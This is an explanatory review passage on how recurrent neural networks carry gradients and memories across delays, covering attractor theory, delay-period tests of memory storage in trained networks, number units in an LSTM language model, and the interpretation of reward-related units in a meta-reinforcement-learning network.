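In the examples so far, memory and gradient have either both survived or both faded. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (Park, Ságodi and Sokół, 2023) explains why this is common but not universal. The gradient depends on whether small differences between two states survive, because a derivative measures the effect of a small change, while memory can also rely on large differences.

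A unit's activity can persist across a delay even when the gradient vanishes. For example, a unit that follows $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$ settles at 0.96 after a positive cue and at $-0.96$ after a negative one, and it stays there indefinitely, so its activity stores the sign of the cue. But near either value, each step multiplies a small difference in activity by about 0.17. The gradient shrinks by the same factor at each step, so after ten steps less than two parts in a hundred million of it remains.

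Park and his co-authors classify networks by their attractors, the states or patterns of activity that a network settles towards. Each resting value of the tanh unit is a point attractor. A continuous attractor is an unbroken line, ring or surface of resting states, so it can hold a graded quantity such as a direction. Small differences along the attractor neither grow nor shrink, so the gradient can cross a delay of any length.

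A periodic attractor, or limit cycle, is a repeating loop of activity. A change to the size of the oscillation fades, but a change to its timing persists, just as a clock set ten minutes forward stays ten minutes ahead. A gradient can therefore pass through the timing. A quasi-periodic attractor combines independent oscillations whose periods have no common multiple, so the joint pattern never exactly repeats. Such a network with $n$ units can have up to $n/2$ directions that preserve small differences.

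| Long-run behaviour | What it can hold over a long delay | Gradient over a long delay | Survives small weight changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point attractor | Nothing | Vanishes | Yes |
| Several point attractors | Which of several alternatives occurred | Vanishes | Yes |
| Continuous attractor | A graded quantity | Persists | Usually not |
| Periodic attractor | One shift in timing | Persists | Yes |
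| Quasi-periodic attractor | Several shifts in timing | Persists | Yes, according to Park and colleagues |

The standard measure for these comparisons is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which a small difference grows or shrinks. For the one-unit network with $a = 0.95$, it is $\ln 0.95$, or about $-0.05$ per step. Gradients vanish when the exponents are negative and explode when they are positive, as in chaotic networks. At zero, differences neither grow nor shrink exponentially. *Gradient Flossing* (2023) adds a term to the loss that holds some of the exponents near zero, and reports better learning on tasks with long delays.

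### The fine-tuning problem

A continuous attractor usually needs exactly the right weights. In the one-unit case, $a$ has to be 1, and at 0.99 almost two thirds of the memory is gone after 100 steps. Every training update changes the weights, so learning can destroy the property that lets the gradient cross the delay. An architecture can avoid this by including a continuous attractor that training cannot change. The original LSTM, which had no forget gate, had one in each cell.

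Park and colleagues favour oscillations because a small weight change normally alters their period without stopping them. This protects the gradient better than the memory, because a memory stored as a shift in an oscillator's phase can be read only by comparison with an unshifted oscillator of the same period. If one oscillator has a period of 100 steps and its reference has a period of 101, they drift apart by about 36 degrees in 1,000 steps. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this reintroduces the fine-tuning problem, and suggest that fixed conduction delays could keep the periods equal in a brain.

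They tested the idea by starting networks with pairs of units that oscillated at different frequencies, then training all the weights by backpropagation through time. In one task, a network with 250 units read ten symbols from an alphabet of eight and had to reproduce them after a delay. With a delay of 100 steps, ordinary tanh networks finished with an average loss of 1.86, close to the 2.08 expected from guessing. The oscillating start reduced the loss to 0.00016. Starting with a random orthogonal matrix, which preserves vector lengths before tanh is applied, reduced it only to 1.35.

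With a delay of 2,000 steps, the oscillating start still reduced the tanh networks' loss from 1.99 to 0.05, but it raised the loss of gated recurrent units, a relative of the LSTM, from 0.22 to 0.35. Each average covers only five networks. The results support oscillation as a useful starting point, but not as the best choice for every architecture. Park and colleagues conjecture more broadly that periodic and quasi-periodic attractors are the only generally robust way to carry gradients indefinitely. Their theory also concerns only very long delays and networks that receive weak input.

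### Near misses are often good enough

In later work, *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024), Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues from the same group weakened the case against continuous attractors. They showed that a small change to the weights typically leaves a slow manifold, a line or surface along which activity drifts slowly, provided that activity returns to the manifold much faster than it moves along it. The average memory error is then at most the delay multiplied by the fastest drift speed. At 0.001 radians per step, for example, a remembered angle would be off by at most 0.256 radians, or about 15 degrees, after the 256 steps used in one of their tasks.

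Plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and gated recurrent units have been trained to remember or update an angle, and every solution examined had a slow manifold. In most cases, the long-run behaviour was a ring of separate resting points. Such a network can hold almost any angle through a short delay, but the stored angle eventually drifts to the nearest stable point. The gradient can also cross a short delay, because small differences along the ring have not had time to disappear. Attractors describe the network's long-run behaviour, which may take longer to appear than any delay in its task.

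*Symmetry, Defects, and Diffusion in Continuous-Memory Recurrent Networks* (Mo, 2026) examines how much different imperfections damage memory. An error of size 0.01 that acts directly on the remembered quantity can change its decay rate by about 0.01, so 37 per cent of a small difference in that quantity remains after 100 steps. If the error reaches the memory only through other directions that decay quickly, the change is on the order of 0.0001, and about 99 per cent remains. Precise tuning therefore matters much more for some combinations of weights than for others.

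Mo also describes the opposite case to the tanh unit, in which a memory fails even though a gradient can still cross the delay. Suppose a network stores a compass heading that drifts by one degree per step. After 90 steps, a heading of north has become east, but two headings that began ten degrees apart are still ten degrees apart. Because that gap stays constant, the exponent is zero, and the drift does not show up in it. Noise can also make a memory wander when the exponent is exactly zero.

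Two other papers present architectures meant to make near-perfect persistence easier to reach. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) reports drift speeds of about 0.001 to 0.0001 in trained networks that scale each unit's activity by the activity of others. *Learning infinite context windows in recurrent architectures via spatial neural computing* (2026) describes a network in which, under certain conditions, eigenvalues stay at size 1 even when the input changes the Jacobian. This holds for the Jacobian at each step separately, but a product of different Jacobians can still grow or shrink.

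### What a recording leaves out

If a unit in a trained recurrent network holds a graded quantity through a delay, a gradient could probably have crossed that delay with those weights, but the unit's activity is not the gradient. In the one-unit network with $a = 0.99$, activity falls from 1 at the cue to 0.90 at step 10, 0.61 at step 50 and 0.37 at the end. The gradient starts from the output error and shrinks as it travels back, from a size of 0.63 at the end to 0.38 at step 50 and 0.26 at step 10. If the correct output were 0 instead of 1, the activity would be identical but the gradient would change sign. A recording of the activity contains no information about the target, so nobody could recover the gradient's sign from it.

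Persistent activity at the end of training doesn't show how the network learned. Park and colleagues found that networks that began with oscillations often lost them during training, and Kurtkaya and colleagues observed one network move from slow points to a limit cycle. Some training methods don't need a gradient to cross the delay. Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, trained networks by regression, with error signals both during the delay and at the end of the trial. Of their 1,524 networks, 703 held memories directly at point attractors, where a long-range gradient would vanish.

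In a transformer, persistent unit activity is even weaker evidence of the gradient's path. A late token can directly use the stored keys and values of an early one, so the gradient can cross thousands of tokens in a single attention step and then travel down through the layers. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) therefore separates depth from generation, and notes that the two coincide in recurrent networks, which apply the same computation at every time step.

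Backpropagation through time keeps its gradients in the training program, separate from the network's forward activity, and needs them only until the next weight update. Some alternatives carry learning information forward while the network runs. Real-time recurrent learning, which *Generalizing E-prop to Deep Networks* (Millidge, 2025) describes as mathematically equivalent to backpropagation through time, tracks how every weight has affected every unit. For a network with 250 units and 62,500 recurrent weights, that takes about 15.6 million numbers. E-prop is a less computationally demanding approximation that uses eligibility traces, which are running records of each connection's recent influence. *Biologically inspired alternatives to backpropagation through time* (2019) found that these traces could bridge a delay. The traces persist and contribute to weight learning, but they belong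 to connections, so a recording of unit activity would not capture them either.

Networks with identical forward dynamics can have entirely different training rules, as Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) point out in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, so evidence about the rule has to come from changes during training. In simulations, *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (2020) used statistics collected across training to tell classes of rules apart, and found activity more reliable than weights when measurements were noisy or covered few units. *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (2022) compared the change in average activity between early and late trials with the change each candidate rule predicted. This comparison could separate supervised from reinforcement learning when the rules' predictions differed enough.

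Researchers who study artificial networks can usually read the learning rule in the training code. They also need the code to determine whether a particular unit supplied the error for the weight updates. A unit's activity in a trained agent may match the TD error that the training program calculated at every step, but the unit supplied that error only if the program read its output.

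## Delay-period tests in networks trained on memory tasks

A memory task gives a trained network a cue, removes it, and later requires an answer that depends on it. During the delay, networks trained on simple tasks store cues in steady activity, sequences of brief activity, the amplitude of an oscillation, or variables that recordings of unit activity would not capture. Most tests for distinguishing these forms of storage come from neuroscience, but artificial networks also allow some interventions that would be impossible in an animal.

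### Measuring activity through the delay

Suppose a recurrent network receives a cue, left or right, waits 30 steps, and then reports which cue it received. The simplest test averages each unit's activity over many trials and checks whether the average stays high during the delay. This test only makes sense if the researcher averages separately for each cue. A unit that stays at 0.5 after either cue looks persistent but carries no information about the cue. If a unit instead stays at 0.5 after "left" and −0.5 after "right", its activity is enough to identify the cue, yet its average over equal numbers of left and right trials is zero.

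Another common measure is the decay time of a unit's autocorrelation. The researcher correlates the unit's activity at one step with its activity $k$ steps later, then fits the curve $e^{-k/\tau}$ to these correlations. The decay time $\tau$ is the number of steps in which the correlation falls to 37 per cent. If a unit keeps 90 per cent of its activity at each step and receives only noise as input, its decay time is about 9.5 steps. Only about 4 per cent of the correlation remains after 30 steps, so this unit would store the cue poorly.

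But the decay time describes all of a unit's fluctuations, and the cue may account for very little of them. Suppose 100 units each carry the cue as 0.2 or −0.2, plus independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1 and changes at every step. Each unit's autocorrelation drops to about 0.04 after one step, so a researcher would class every unit as fast. When all 100 units are averaged, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the sign of the average gives the correct cue about 98 per cent of the time at any moment in the delay.

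Conversely, a long decay time can wrongly suggest that a unit holds a stimulus. Researchers often measure decay time while the network or animal is still waiting for the first stimulus. In the task used in *Strong inhibitory signaling underlies stable temporal dynamics and working memory* (2021), for example, each trial began with one second without input, before two quarter-second stimuli that the network had to compare. A decay time measured then shows how slowly a unit's activity can change, but not whether the unit holds a stimulus, because none has been presented yet.

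Decoding uses the activity of many units together. The researcher records the units at step 5 on many trials, trains a probe to read the cue from their activity, and tests the probe on new trials at the same step. Repeating this for every step shows when the units carry the cue. The researcher can then test the step-5 probe on activity from step 25. If it still works, the units carry the cue in the same pattern as before. If only a probe trained at step 25 works, the units still carry the cue, but in a different pattern.

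When activity is sequential, one group of units might carry the cue for the first ten steps, a second group for the next ten and a third for the rest. A probe trained on the first group would perform at chance by step 15, even though the network still stored the cue. If the cue instead sets the sign of an oscillation, the same probe will be wrong on every trial half a cycle later. Accuracy far below chance is therefore good evidence that the network still stores the cue in a form that changes over time.

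A probe can decode the cue steadily throughout the delay even if the activity of individual units changes. If one unit's cue signal falls from 0.8 to 0.2 while another's rises from 0.2 to 0.8 at the same rate, their sum stays at 1, and a probe that adds them works throughout. Ghazizadeh and Ching trained their networks partly to keep such a weighted sum constant through the delay, so the success of a fixed readout in those networks reflects the training method as well as the task.

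### Lengthening the delay and disturbing the state

Ordinary trials don't show how long a memory would last, so the researcher can test the network with a delay much longer than any in training. If it still answers correctly after 150 steps, it has probably settled into a stable state. A gradual loss of accuracy suggests that the memory fades or drifts. A sudden failure just after step 30 is harder to interpret, because the network may still hold the cue but have answered at the time it learned in training. Decoding the cue during the extra steps can distinguish forgetting from bad timing.

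Disturbing the network's state midway through the delay can help locate the memory. If the network recovers from pushes in most directions but outputs the wrong cue after a push in one direction, the memory probably lies along that direction. A more specific test is to stop a "left" trial and a "right" trial at step 20, swap the activity of chosen units between them, and let both trials finish. If the answers switch, those units carried the cue that the network used. Otherwise, the network used another store, or copies in the remaining units.

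Swapping hidden states is informative when the swap covers only some of the units, or when the network has a second place to store information. Swapping the entire hidden state of a plain recurrent network proves nothing, because the cue can't be stored anywhere else and the answers have to switch. The table gives the expected results for four kinds of storage that researchers have found in trained networks. In the fourth kind, the connections change briefly with use.

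| What holds the cue | Probe trained early and tested late | Delay much longer than in training | Activity of all units swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady activity at a stable state | Works | Memory lasts | Answers switch |
| A sequence of brief activity | Usually fails | Memory ends with the sequence, unless the sequence repeats | Answers switch |
| The size of an oscillation | Depends on the moment | Memory lasts until every oscillation is the same size | Answers switch |
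| Short-term changes in synapses | Fails | Memory fades as the synapses recover | Answers stay the same |

### Steady activity, sequences and slow drift

In *A diverse range of factors affect the nature of neural representations underlying short-term memory*, Orhan and Ma (2019) trained recurrent networks on several memory tasks, varying both the tasks and the networks. The networks' activity ranged from nearly steady to clearly sequential. Sequences were stronger when every delay had the same length than when the length varied from trial to trial. Tasks with more complicated timing also led to stronger sequences.

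The effect of a fixed delay makes sense because a sequence of activity tracks time as well as holding the cue. If the answer is always due at step 30, the network can trigger it with whichever units are active then. If the answer might be due at any moment, the same output connections have to work at every step, which is easier when the pattern of activity stays the same. Changing only the variability of the delay could therefore make units that appeared persistent appear transient.

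Networks trained on the same task can solve it in different ways. Ghazizadeh and Ching trained 1,524 networks to compare two noisy stimuli separated by a delay. To classify the solutions, they stopped each trial at the end of the delay and let the network keep running without input. In the 703 networks that stored memories directly at point attractors, the activity stayed where it was. In another 534, it moved to a resting state that was the same for every stimulus. A further 182 fell into a repeating cycle, and in the remaining 105 the outcome depended on the stimulus.

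The 534 networks stored the stimulus while their activity drifted along a slow manifold towards a state that held no information about it. The activity of individual units rose and fell during the delay, and units that peaked at similar times had stronger connections to each other.

Ghazizadeh and Ching then stretched the delay to as much as five times its trained length. The networks that used steady activity were almost unaffected. The drifting networks tolerated delays up to twice the trained length, but beyond that their activity moved further and further from the pattern needed to process the second stimulus. This difference between the two groups did not show in their performance on trials of ordinary length.

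Adding noise to the first stimulus had the opposite effect. The steady networks failed after modest disturbances, while the drifting ones coped even when the noise had more than ten times the variance of the stimulus. Noise that builds up during the stimulus can push a network towards the wrong stable state, and the network then holds the wrong memory as firmly as it would have held the right one. Because the noise came before the delay, the experiment tested how memories form. It doesn't show that steady activity is fragile once a network has reached the correct state.

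The networks' starting weights also affected the type of activity. Strong random feedback connections, which return the output to the units, favoured steady activity. When these connections were weaker, only slow drift and cycles appeared. The sparsity of the initial connections had no significant effect. Whether a unit's activity persists may therefore depend on how the researcher initialised the network, even when the memory task is the same.

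### A change after the answer

The most striking effect of task design in Kurtkaya and colleagues' study comes from a period after the network has used its memory. In their simplest task, a network starts in a set state, keeps its output at 0 through a delay, then switches it to 1 for a short response period. No fixed pattern of activity can solve this task, because the units' activity must change when the response is due. The trained networks all solved it with sequences of activity, which two different mechanisms produced.

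Some networks used slow points, regions of the state space where activity almost stops. The state moved slowly through one of these regions during the delay, then left it to produce the response. Other networks used a limit cycle, a repeating loop of activity, and produced the response partway round it. Both kinds gave the same results within the trial. When the networks ran past the end of the trial, those with slow points settled into steady activity, while those with limit cycles repeated the same sequence.

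The cycle was a surprise because the task had nothing periodic in it. Larger learning rates and longer delays both favoured cycles. The simplified models suggest that this is because the largest workable learning rate falls less steeply with the delay for a cycle than for slow points. At a given learning rate, slow points therefore stop being learnable at a shorter delay than cycles do.

Kurtkaya and colleagues next required some networks to return their output to 0 for 30 milliseconds after the response. These networks mostly learned limit cycles, whereas networks trained without the extra period typically ended at a stable resting state. Both groups did the task about equally well. A limit cycle suits the new requirement because continuing round the loop brings the output back to 0, whereas a network at rest in the response state needs another mechanism to leave it.

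A comparison of mechanisms across slightly more than 25,000 networks showed the same pattern in a more standard task with two cues and two possible responses. When the task had no post-response period, slow points appeared at short delays and cycles became more common as the delay grew. Adding the period eliminated the slow points. Trial length had almost no influence on the mechanism in a control task that no longer required memory, so the effect seems to come from having to hold the information and not just from running for longer.

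A cycle of activity could mislead a researcher looking for responses to reward. If the cycle repeats just after the trial, units that were active during the delay will become active again at about the time an outcome might arrive. Running the network for longer without the outcome would show whether the activity depends on it. The network's weights can stay fixed however long it runs, but Kurtkaya and colleagues point out that this kind of test may not work in a brain, whose connections can reorganise between the start and end of a trial.

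### Memory in the size of an oscillation

A network can also store a graded quantity in oscillations. Ichikawa and Kaneko (2021), in *Short-term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, trained a network of 256 units to compare the frequencies of two noisy sine waves. Each wave lasted 15 time units, with a delay of 30 between them. The network answered correctly more than 95 per cent of the time when the frequencies differed by more than 1, on a scale from 1 to 5.

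During the delay, all the activity oscillated, and higher frequencies in the first wave produced smaller oscillations. This relationship was missing at the start of the delay and strong by the end, so the network spent part of the delay converting the information into its final form. It also discarded the phase of the wave, which was irrelevant to the answer. Waves with the same frequency but different phases ended at different points on a loop of the same size.

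A linear probe, which applies a threshold to a weighted sum of unit activities, can miss a memory stored in the amplitude of an oscillation. Suppose two units oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart, with amplitude 1 after one cue and 2 after the other, and trials are spread evenly across the phases of the cycle. Each unit's activity then averages zero after either cue, and even the best linear probe identifies the cue in only two thirds of trials. Yet the sum of the two units' squared activities is 1 after the first cue and 4 after the second on every trial. Poor performance by a linear probe may therefore reflect how the memory is stored rather than a missing memory.

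When the second wave arrived, it pushed the trained network's state in one direction if the first oscillation was large and in the opposite direction if it was small, which separated the two answers. To find out how long the memory would last, Ichikawa and Kaneko removed the second wave and kept the network running. The oscillations slowly grew until they all reached the same limit cycle, at which point the original frequencies were indistinguishable.

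The network took about twelve times as long to reach the cycle as the first wave and the delay lasted together. Only the temporary activity before the cycle was useful as a memory, although the cycle itself would last forever. The time to reach the cycle lengthened during training as accuracy improved, which suggests that the network learned the task partly by making its memory decay more slowly.

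The network used amplitude in the same way when it compared the slopes or noise levels of two signals, and when training delays were three times as long. Delays in the original training varied from 25 to 35 time units, and the network still didn't settle into steady activity, so a variable delay doesn't guarantee persistent units. This is consistent with the trend found by Orhan and Ma, because the range of delays was fairly narrow.

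### Memory with little delay activity

The networks described so far all held their memories somewhere in the units' activity. *Circuit mechanisms for the maintenance and manipulation of information in working memory* (Masse, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes networks that could also hold memories in their connections. Each connection had a trained weight, fixed during the task, and an efficacy that changed with recent use. The efficacy was the amount of available neurotransmitter multiplied by the fraction each signal released, two quantities borrowed from models of real synapses.

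For example, a strong cue might raise the released fraction from 0.2 to 0.6 while reducing the available neurotransmitter from 1.0 to 0.8. The efficacy would rise from 0.2 to 0.48. If the unit fell silent and then signaled again before the synapse recovered, its signal through that connection would have 2.4 times its usual effect. The network would have stored the cue without any activity during the delay. This is not weight learning, because the change disappears within seconds and leaves the trained weights as they were.

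Masse and colleagues trained 20 networks on each task. In the basic task, the network saw a direction of motion, waited, saw a second direction and reported whether the two matched. The researchers trained one set of probes on the units' activity and another on the synaptic efficacies. In some networks, the first direction had almost disappeared from the activity by the end of the delay but was still easy to read from the efficacies.

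Decoding alone could not show which store the networks used, so the researchers shuffled each store separately. Just before the second direction appeared, they randomly reassigned the units' activity among trials, left each trial's synaptic efficacies in place, and let the network finish. They then shuffled the efficacies and left the activity in place. In networks with little delay activity, shuffling the activity had little effect on accuracy, while shuffling the efficacies caused many errors. The memory that determined the answer was therefore in the synapses, and a lack of persistent activity in the units would not have shown that the network had no memory.

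Synaptic storage worked only when the delay was short enough, and it was less suited to tasks that required the network to transform what it remembered. For example, networks developed more persistent activity when the correct match was the remembered direction rotated by 90 degrees. Across tasks, persistent activity increased with the amount of manipulation required. The training also penalised high activity, which probably favoured low activity where the task allowed it, so the exact amount of delay activity may differ in networks trained without this penalty.

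Distractors are a less effective way to locate this kind of memory. In *Robust and brain-like working memory through short-term synaptic plasticity*, Kozachkov, Tauber and colleagues (2022) trained networks with and without changing synapses to remember an object. Both kinds kept the memory despite distractors in the middle of the delay. This showed that the memory was robust, but not whether activity alone or activity and synapses together had protected it.

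Most artificial networks don't have synapses like these, but the shuffling test also applies to an LSTM's cells and a transformer's key-value cache. A researcher could swap the cells between two trials while leaving the outputs alone, or swap the cached entries for an early word between two texts, and see which answer each network gives.

Synaptic storage can make a memory look like a surprise signal. *Adaptation supports short-term memory in a visual change detection task* compares persistent activity with synaptic storage in a task where mice and artificial networks had to notice when a repeating image changed. A synapse that weakens with use passes on less of the signal each time the same image appears. If a unit's response falls from 1.0 to 0.5 over several repeats, a new image that arrives through fresh synapses brings it back to 1.0. This increase occurs because recent use had not weakened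 the new image's synapses, and it involves no calculation of expected reward.

### Grammatical number in a language model

Persistent activity can be easy to find yet unrelated to reward. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied a network trained only to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. It had two layers of 650 LSTM units each. The task requires memory because an English present-tense verb has to agree with its subject even when other words come between them. After "the dogs beside the gate", the network should predict "bark" and not "barks". "Gate" is a distractor because it is singular and closer to the verb.

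Lakretz and colleagues set each unit to zero in turn and measured how often the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. Two units had the largest effects. Removing one caused many errors after singular subjects, and removing the other caused many after plural subjects. Accuracy fell close to chance when a noun between the subject and the verb differed from the subject in number. They called these two units long-range number units.

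Lesions did much less damage in simple sentences, where the verb was right next to its subject. Other units tracked whether the most recent noun was singular or plural, which was enough to choose the verb when no second noun came between it and the subject. A lesion test that used only simple sentences would have missed the two most important units for harder sentences. The intact network's accuracy would not have revealed the mistake, since it was high on both kinds.

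The long-range units used their gates to keep information. When the subject appeared, the input gate opened and the cell took on a value for the subject's number. The forget gate then stayed near 1 and the input gate near 0 until the verb, so the intervening noun did not overwrite the stored number. This is much stronger evidence for storage than persistence alone, because it identifies when the information entered, what protected it and which predictions failed without it.

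Lakretz and colleagues also found a unit that stayed active between the subject and its verb, whether the subject was singular or plural. It tracked the structure of the sentence, in effect marking that a verb was still to come. All three units would count as persistent by most definitions, and they could easily resemble value units if an agent received a reward at the verb. The structural unit, for example, would stay active until the reward came and then switch off.

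The number units could cause the same confusion if an agent with these units earned 2 points for completing a plural sentence correctly and 1 point for a singular one. The plural unit's activity would match the expected reward throughout the delay, and removing the unit would lower the agent's score. If the experimenter then swapped the rewards and gave the agent time to adjust, a value unit would become more active for singular sentences, while the plural unit would still respond to plural subjects.

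## Matching units to reward variables in a network trained by reinforcement learning

The language model with number units never received a reward. In an agent trained by reinforcement learning, units that correlate with reward variables are easy to find, but their function is harder to determine. Wang and Kurth-Nelson found several kinds of these units in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, the 2018 study that included the simulated version of Harlow's task. Their network learned new problems while its weights were frozen, but the unit correlations don't establish which algorithm it used.

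### A network that learns to choose between two arms

In most of the simulations, a single layer of 48 LSTM units received the current observation, the last action and the last reward. One set of output connections turned the units' activity into a probability for each action, and another turned it into a single number that estimated the current value.

The training method, advantage actor-critic, compares what happened after each step with what the network expected:

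$$\delta_t = R_t - V(s_t)$$

$R_t$ is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed, plus a value estimate for rewards after the recorded stretch ends. $V(s_t)$ is the network's value estimate at step $t$. When $\delta_t$ is positive, training raises the value estimate and makes the chosen action more likely in similar circumstances. Both updates reach the LSTM's weights through backpropagation through time.

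The basic task was a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines with unknown odds. The odds stayed fixed within each 100-trial episode and changed between episodes. After training on many such problems, the network was tested on new ones with its weights frozen. It tried both machines and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard bandit algorithms.

How the network learned depended on the problems it had trained on. In one version, the two arms' reward probabilities always added up to 1, so each pull gave information about both. If every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start and the first pull of the left arm is rewarded, the best estimate for the left arm rises to 2/3. The estimate for the right arm stays at 1/2 when the arms are independent but falls to 1/3 when they are linked, which makes the gap between the arms twice as wide.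 The network trained on linked arms found the better arm faster. A learner that updates only the arm it has just pulled would struggle to match that speed.

### What frozen weights prove

When the network's weights are fixed, its output can depend only on its current input and its hidden state. The input includes the last action and reward, so even a network without memory could improve a little by staying with an arm that was just rewarded and switching after a loss. If the arms give a reward 75 and 25 per cent of the time, this rule picks the better arm on half of first trials and on 75 per cent of all later trials.

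Any later improvement must depend on information in the hidden state. Wang and Kurth-Nelson's network moved gradually from trying both arms to choosing the better one, and took longer when the arms gave rewards 60 and 40 per cent of the time than when they gave them 75 and 25 per cent of the time. We can therefore conclude, without recording from any units, that the learning must have taken place in the network's activity.

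Training doesn't always produce this ability. In the simulated Harlow task, only 14 of 50 networks reached the best performance, and the published learning curves average over those 14. The same architecture did equally well when trained on a version in which the unrewarded image changed on every trial, so that remembering which image to avoid didn't help. The architecture can therefore learn to recognise the rewarded image, although networks trained on the original task may have used a different method.

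### Correlating units with reward variables

For the main analysis of single units, Wang and Kurth-Nelson copied a task in which monkeys chose between two targets. The chance of reward at a target depended on how long the monkey had ignored it:

$$p(a) = 1 - [1 - p_0(a)]^{n(a)+1}$$

Here $p_0(a)$ is the target's baseline chance of reward and $n(a)$ is the number of trials since it was last chosen. If the baselines are 0.4 and 0.1, a monkey should usually pick the 0.4 target. But after four trials without being chosen, the 0.1 target's chance of reward rises to 41 per cent, and it becomes the better choice. The current values therefore depend on past choices as well as past rewards.

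Like the monkeys, the network divided its choices roughly in proportion to the reward each target had given. It also did this with baselines that were left out of training. Those baselines lay between ranges used in training, so the result is limited evidence of a general learning rule.

Wang and Kurth-Nelson then took each unit's activity at the start of a trial and calculated its partial correlation with four variables:

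- the previous action;
- the previous reward;
- the interaction of the two, which distinguishes a reward on the left from a reward on the right;
- the current value of choosing left.

A partial correlation measures how closely two variables vary together after accounting for the others. The analysis included only the left target's value because the two targets' values were strongly negatively correlated (−0.95). Different units correlated with each of the four variables, as did different neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex. Nearly all the units also encoded the upcoming action, generally more strongly than any of the four variables.

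Some of these correlations are unavoidable. The previous action and reward are inputs to the network, so some units will respond to them. The network's preference for left over right is a weighted sum of its units' activity, so if its choices follow value, some units have to vary with value. This would be true whether the network stored values, counted wins, or kept a list of recent outcomes.

The strong coding of the upcoming action makes the value correlations harder to interpret. If a unit encodes only the upcoming action, and its activity has a correlation of 0.8 with that action, it will also have a correlation of 0.48 with value whenever action and value have a correlation of 0.6. Its partial correlation with value, controlling for action, would be zero. But the analysis did not include the upcoming action among its four variables, so some apparent value units may have been action units.

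The analysis didn't test for prediction error. In a one-armed task with a learning rate of 0.3, an estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.65 after a reward of 1. The prediction error is 0.5, and the reward minus the new estimate is 0.35. At this learning rate, the second number is always 0.7 times the first, so a unit that carried the error would correlate positively with the previous reward and negatively with the updated value. The published figure shows only the absolute size of each correlation, so this unit would look the same as one that added reward and value together.

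### Volatility units and fast learning rates

Another simulation tested whether the network adjusted its learning rate. In stable blocks, an arm's chance of giving a reward stayed at 25 or 75 per cent for 100 trials. In volatile blocks, it switched between 20 and 80 per cent every 25 trials. A good learner should rely more on recent outcomes in volatile blocks, because older ones go out of date sooner. People do this, and the network also did it with its weights frozen.

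Wang and Kurth-Nelson estimated the network's learning rate from its choices alone, by fitting the Rescorla–Wagner rule to ten trials at a time. They checked the method on a simulated learner with a fixed learning rate and recovered the correct value. The network's estimated rates were orders of magnitude above 0.00005, the learning rate used to train its weights in this simulation. The two kinds of rate are only loosely comparable, because the estimated rate scales a change to a value estimate and the training rate scales a gradient. Learning while the weights are frozen is much better evidence that the network's learning is separate from its training.

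A network can show a changing learning rate without storing one. Consider an observer that knows one arm gives a reward on 80 per cent of trials and the other on 20 per cent, and is 90 per cent sure that the left arm is the better one. Its expected reward from the left arm is 0.74. If that arm then gives no reward, Bayes' rule lowers the observer's confidence to 69 per cent and the expected reward to 0.62. If the observer also knows that the arms swap with a probability of 0.2 after each trial, the expected reward falls to 0.57 instead. Fitting the Rescorla–Wagner rule to these estimates would give learning rates of 0.17 and 0.23, although the observer only updated a belief and used neither a learning rate nor a prediction error.

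The researchers also looked for units that tracked volatility. Within each test episode, they regressed each unit's activity on the true volatility, together with the previous reward, the next action and the current chance of reward. In an average episode, 37 per cent of the units, or about 18 of 48, passed a significance test corrected for the number of units.

Volatility changed only once in each 200-trial episode, so a unit that simply drifted over time could also pass the test. A second analysis avoided this problem by comparing units across episodes at the same trial, but the 37 per cent figure comes from the analysis within episodes. Training had also linked volatility to certainty, because in volatile periods one arm always gave a reward and the other never did. Wang and Kurth-Nelson report similar results from networks trained without this link.

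If the units track volatility, they might set the network's learning rate, or they might only reflect how often recent outcomes have been surprising. A researcher could test this by holding the units at their stable-block activity during a volatile block. If they set the learning rate, the network should follow each switch more slowly.

### Where the simulated prediction error comes from

The study is best known to neuroscientists as a theory of dopamine, and several simulations compare the network's prediction errors with dopamine recordings. The researchers calculated these errors outside the LSTM, by applying the TD formula to its value output at successive steps. The architecture diagram also shows the error outside the recurrent units. The training program uses errors of this general kind to adjust the weights. The weights are frozen at test, so in most of the simulations the error has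 no effect on the network.

One of these comparisons used a task in which one of two targets was rewarded, and the rewarded target occasionally switched. When monkeys discovered that one target had changed, their dopamine response to the other target changed too, before they had any new experience of it. The prediction errors calculated from the network showed the same pattern. This is evidence that the network's value output reflected the structure of the task, but it does not identify a unit that computes prediction error.

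The network's activity at the start of a trial also differed depending on which target was currently rewarded. If both targets are equally likely to appear next, the expected reward at that moment is the same whichever one is rewarded. The difference in activity must then represent a fact about the task rather than value, although the network needs that fact to calculate value once a target appears.

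Another comparison used the two-step task. Action A usually leads to state 1 and action B to state 2, but each action leads to the other state 20 per cent of the time. One state gives a reward 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and these probabilities occasionally swap. If A happens to lead to state 2 and the choice is rewarded, a simple learner will repeat A. A model-based learner, which uses the task's structure, will switch to B because B leads to state 2 more often.

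The network behaved like a model-based algorithm. Such an algorithm explained 89 per cent of the variance in the network's calculated errors. The part of a simpler algorithm's errors that was unrelated to the model-based errors explained almost none. But the model-based algorithm in this comparison only had to update an estimate of which state was currently better and then choose the route most likely to lead there, so the network could have matched it without searching through possible futures.

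In DeepMind's summary of the study, Wang and colleagues say that learning with frozen weights shows that the dopamine-like signal also conveys information about task structure. Most of the simulations don't fully support this claim. Their networks received plain reward as an input, so learning with frozen weights shows that information about reward affected the networks' activity, but not that a prediction error did.

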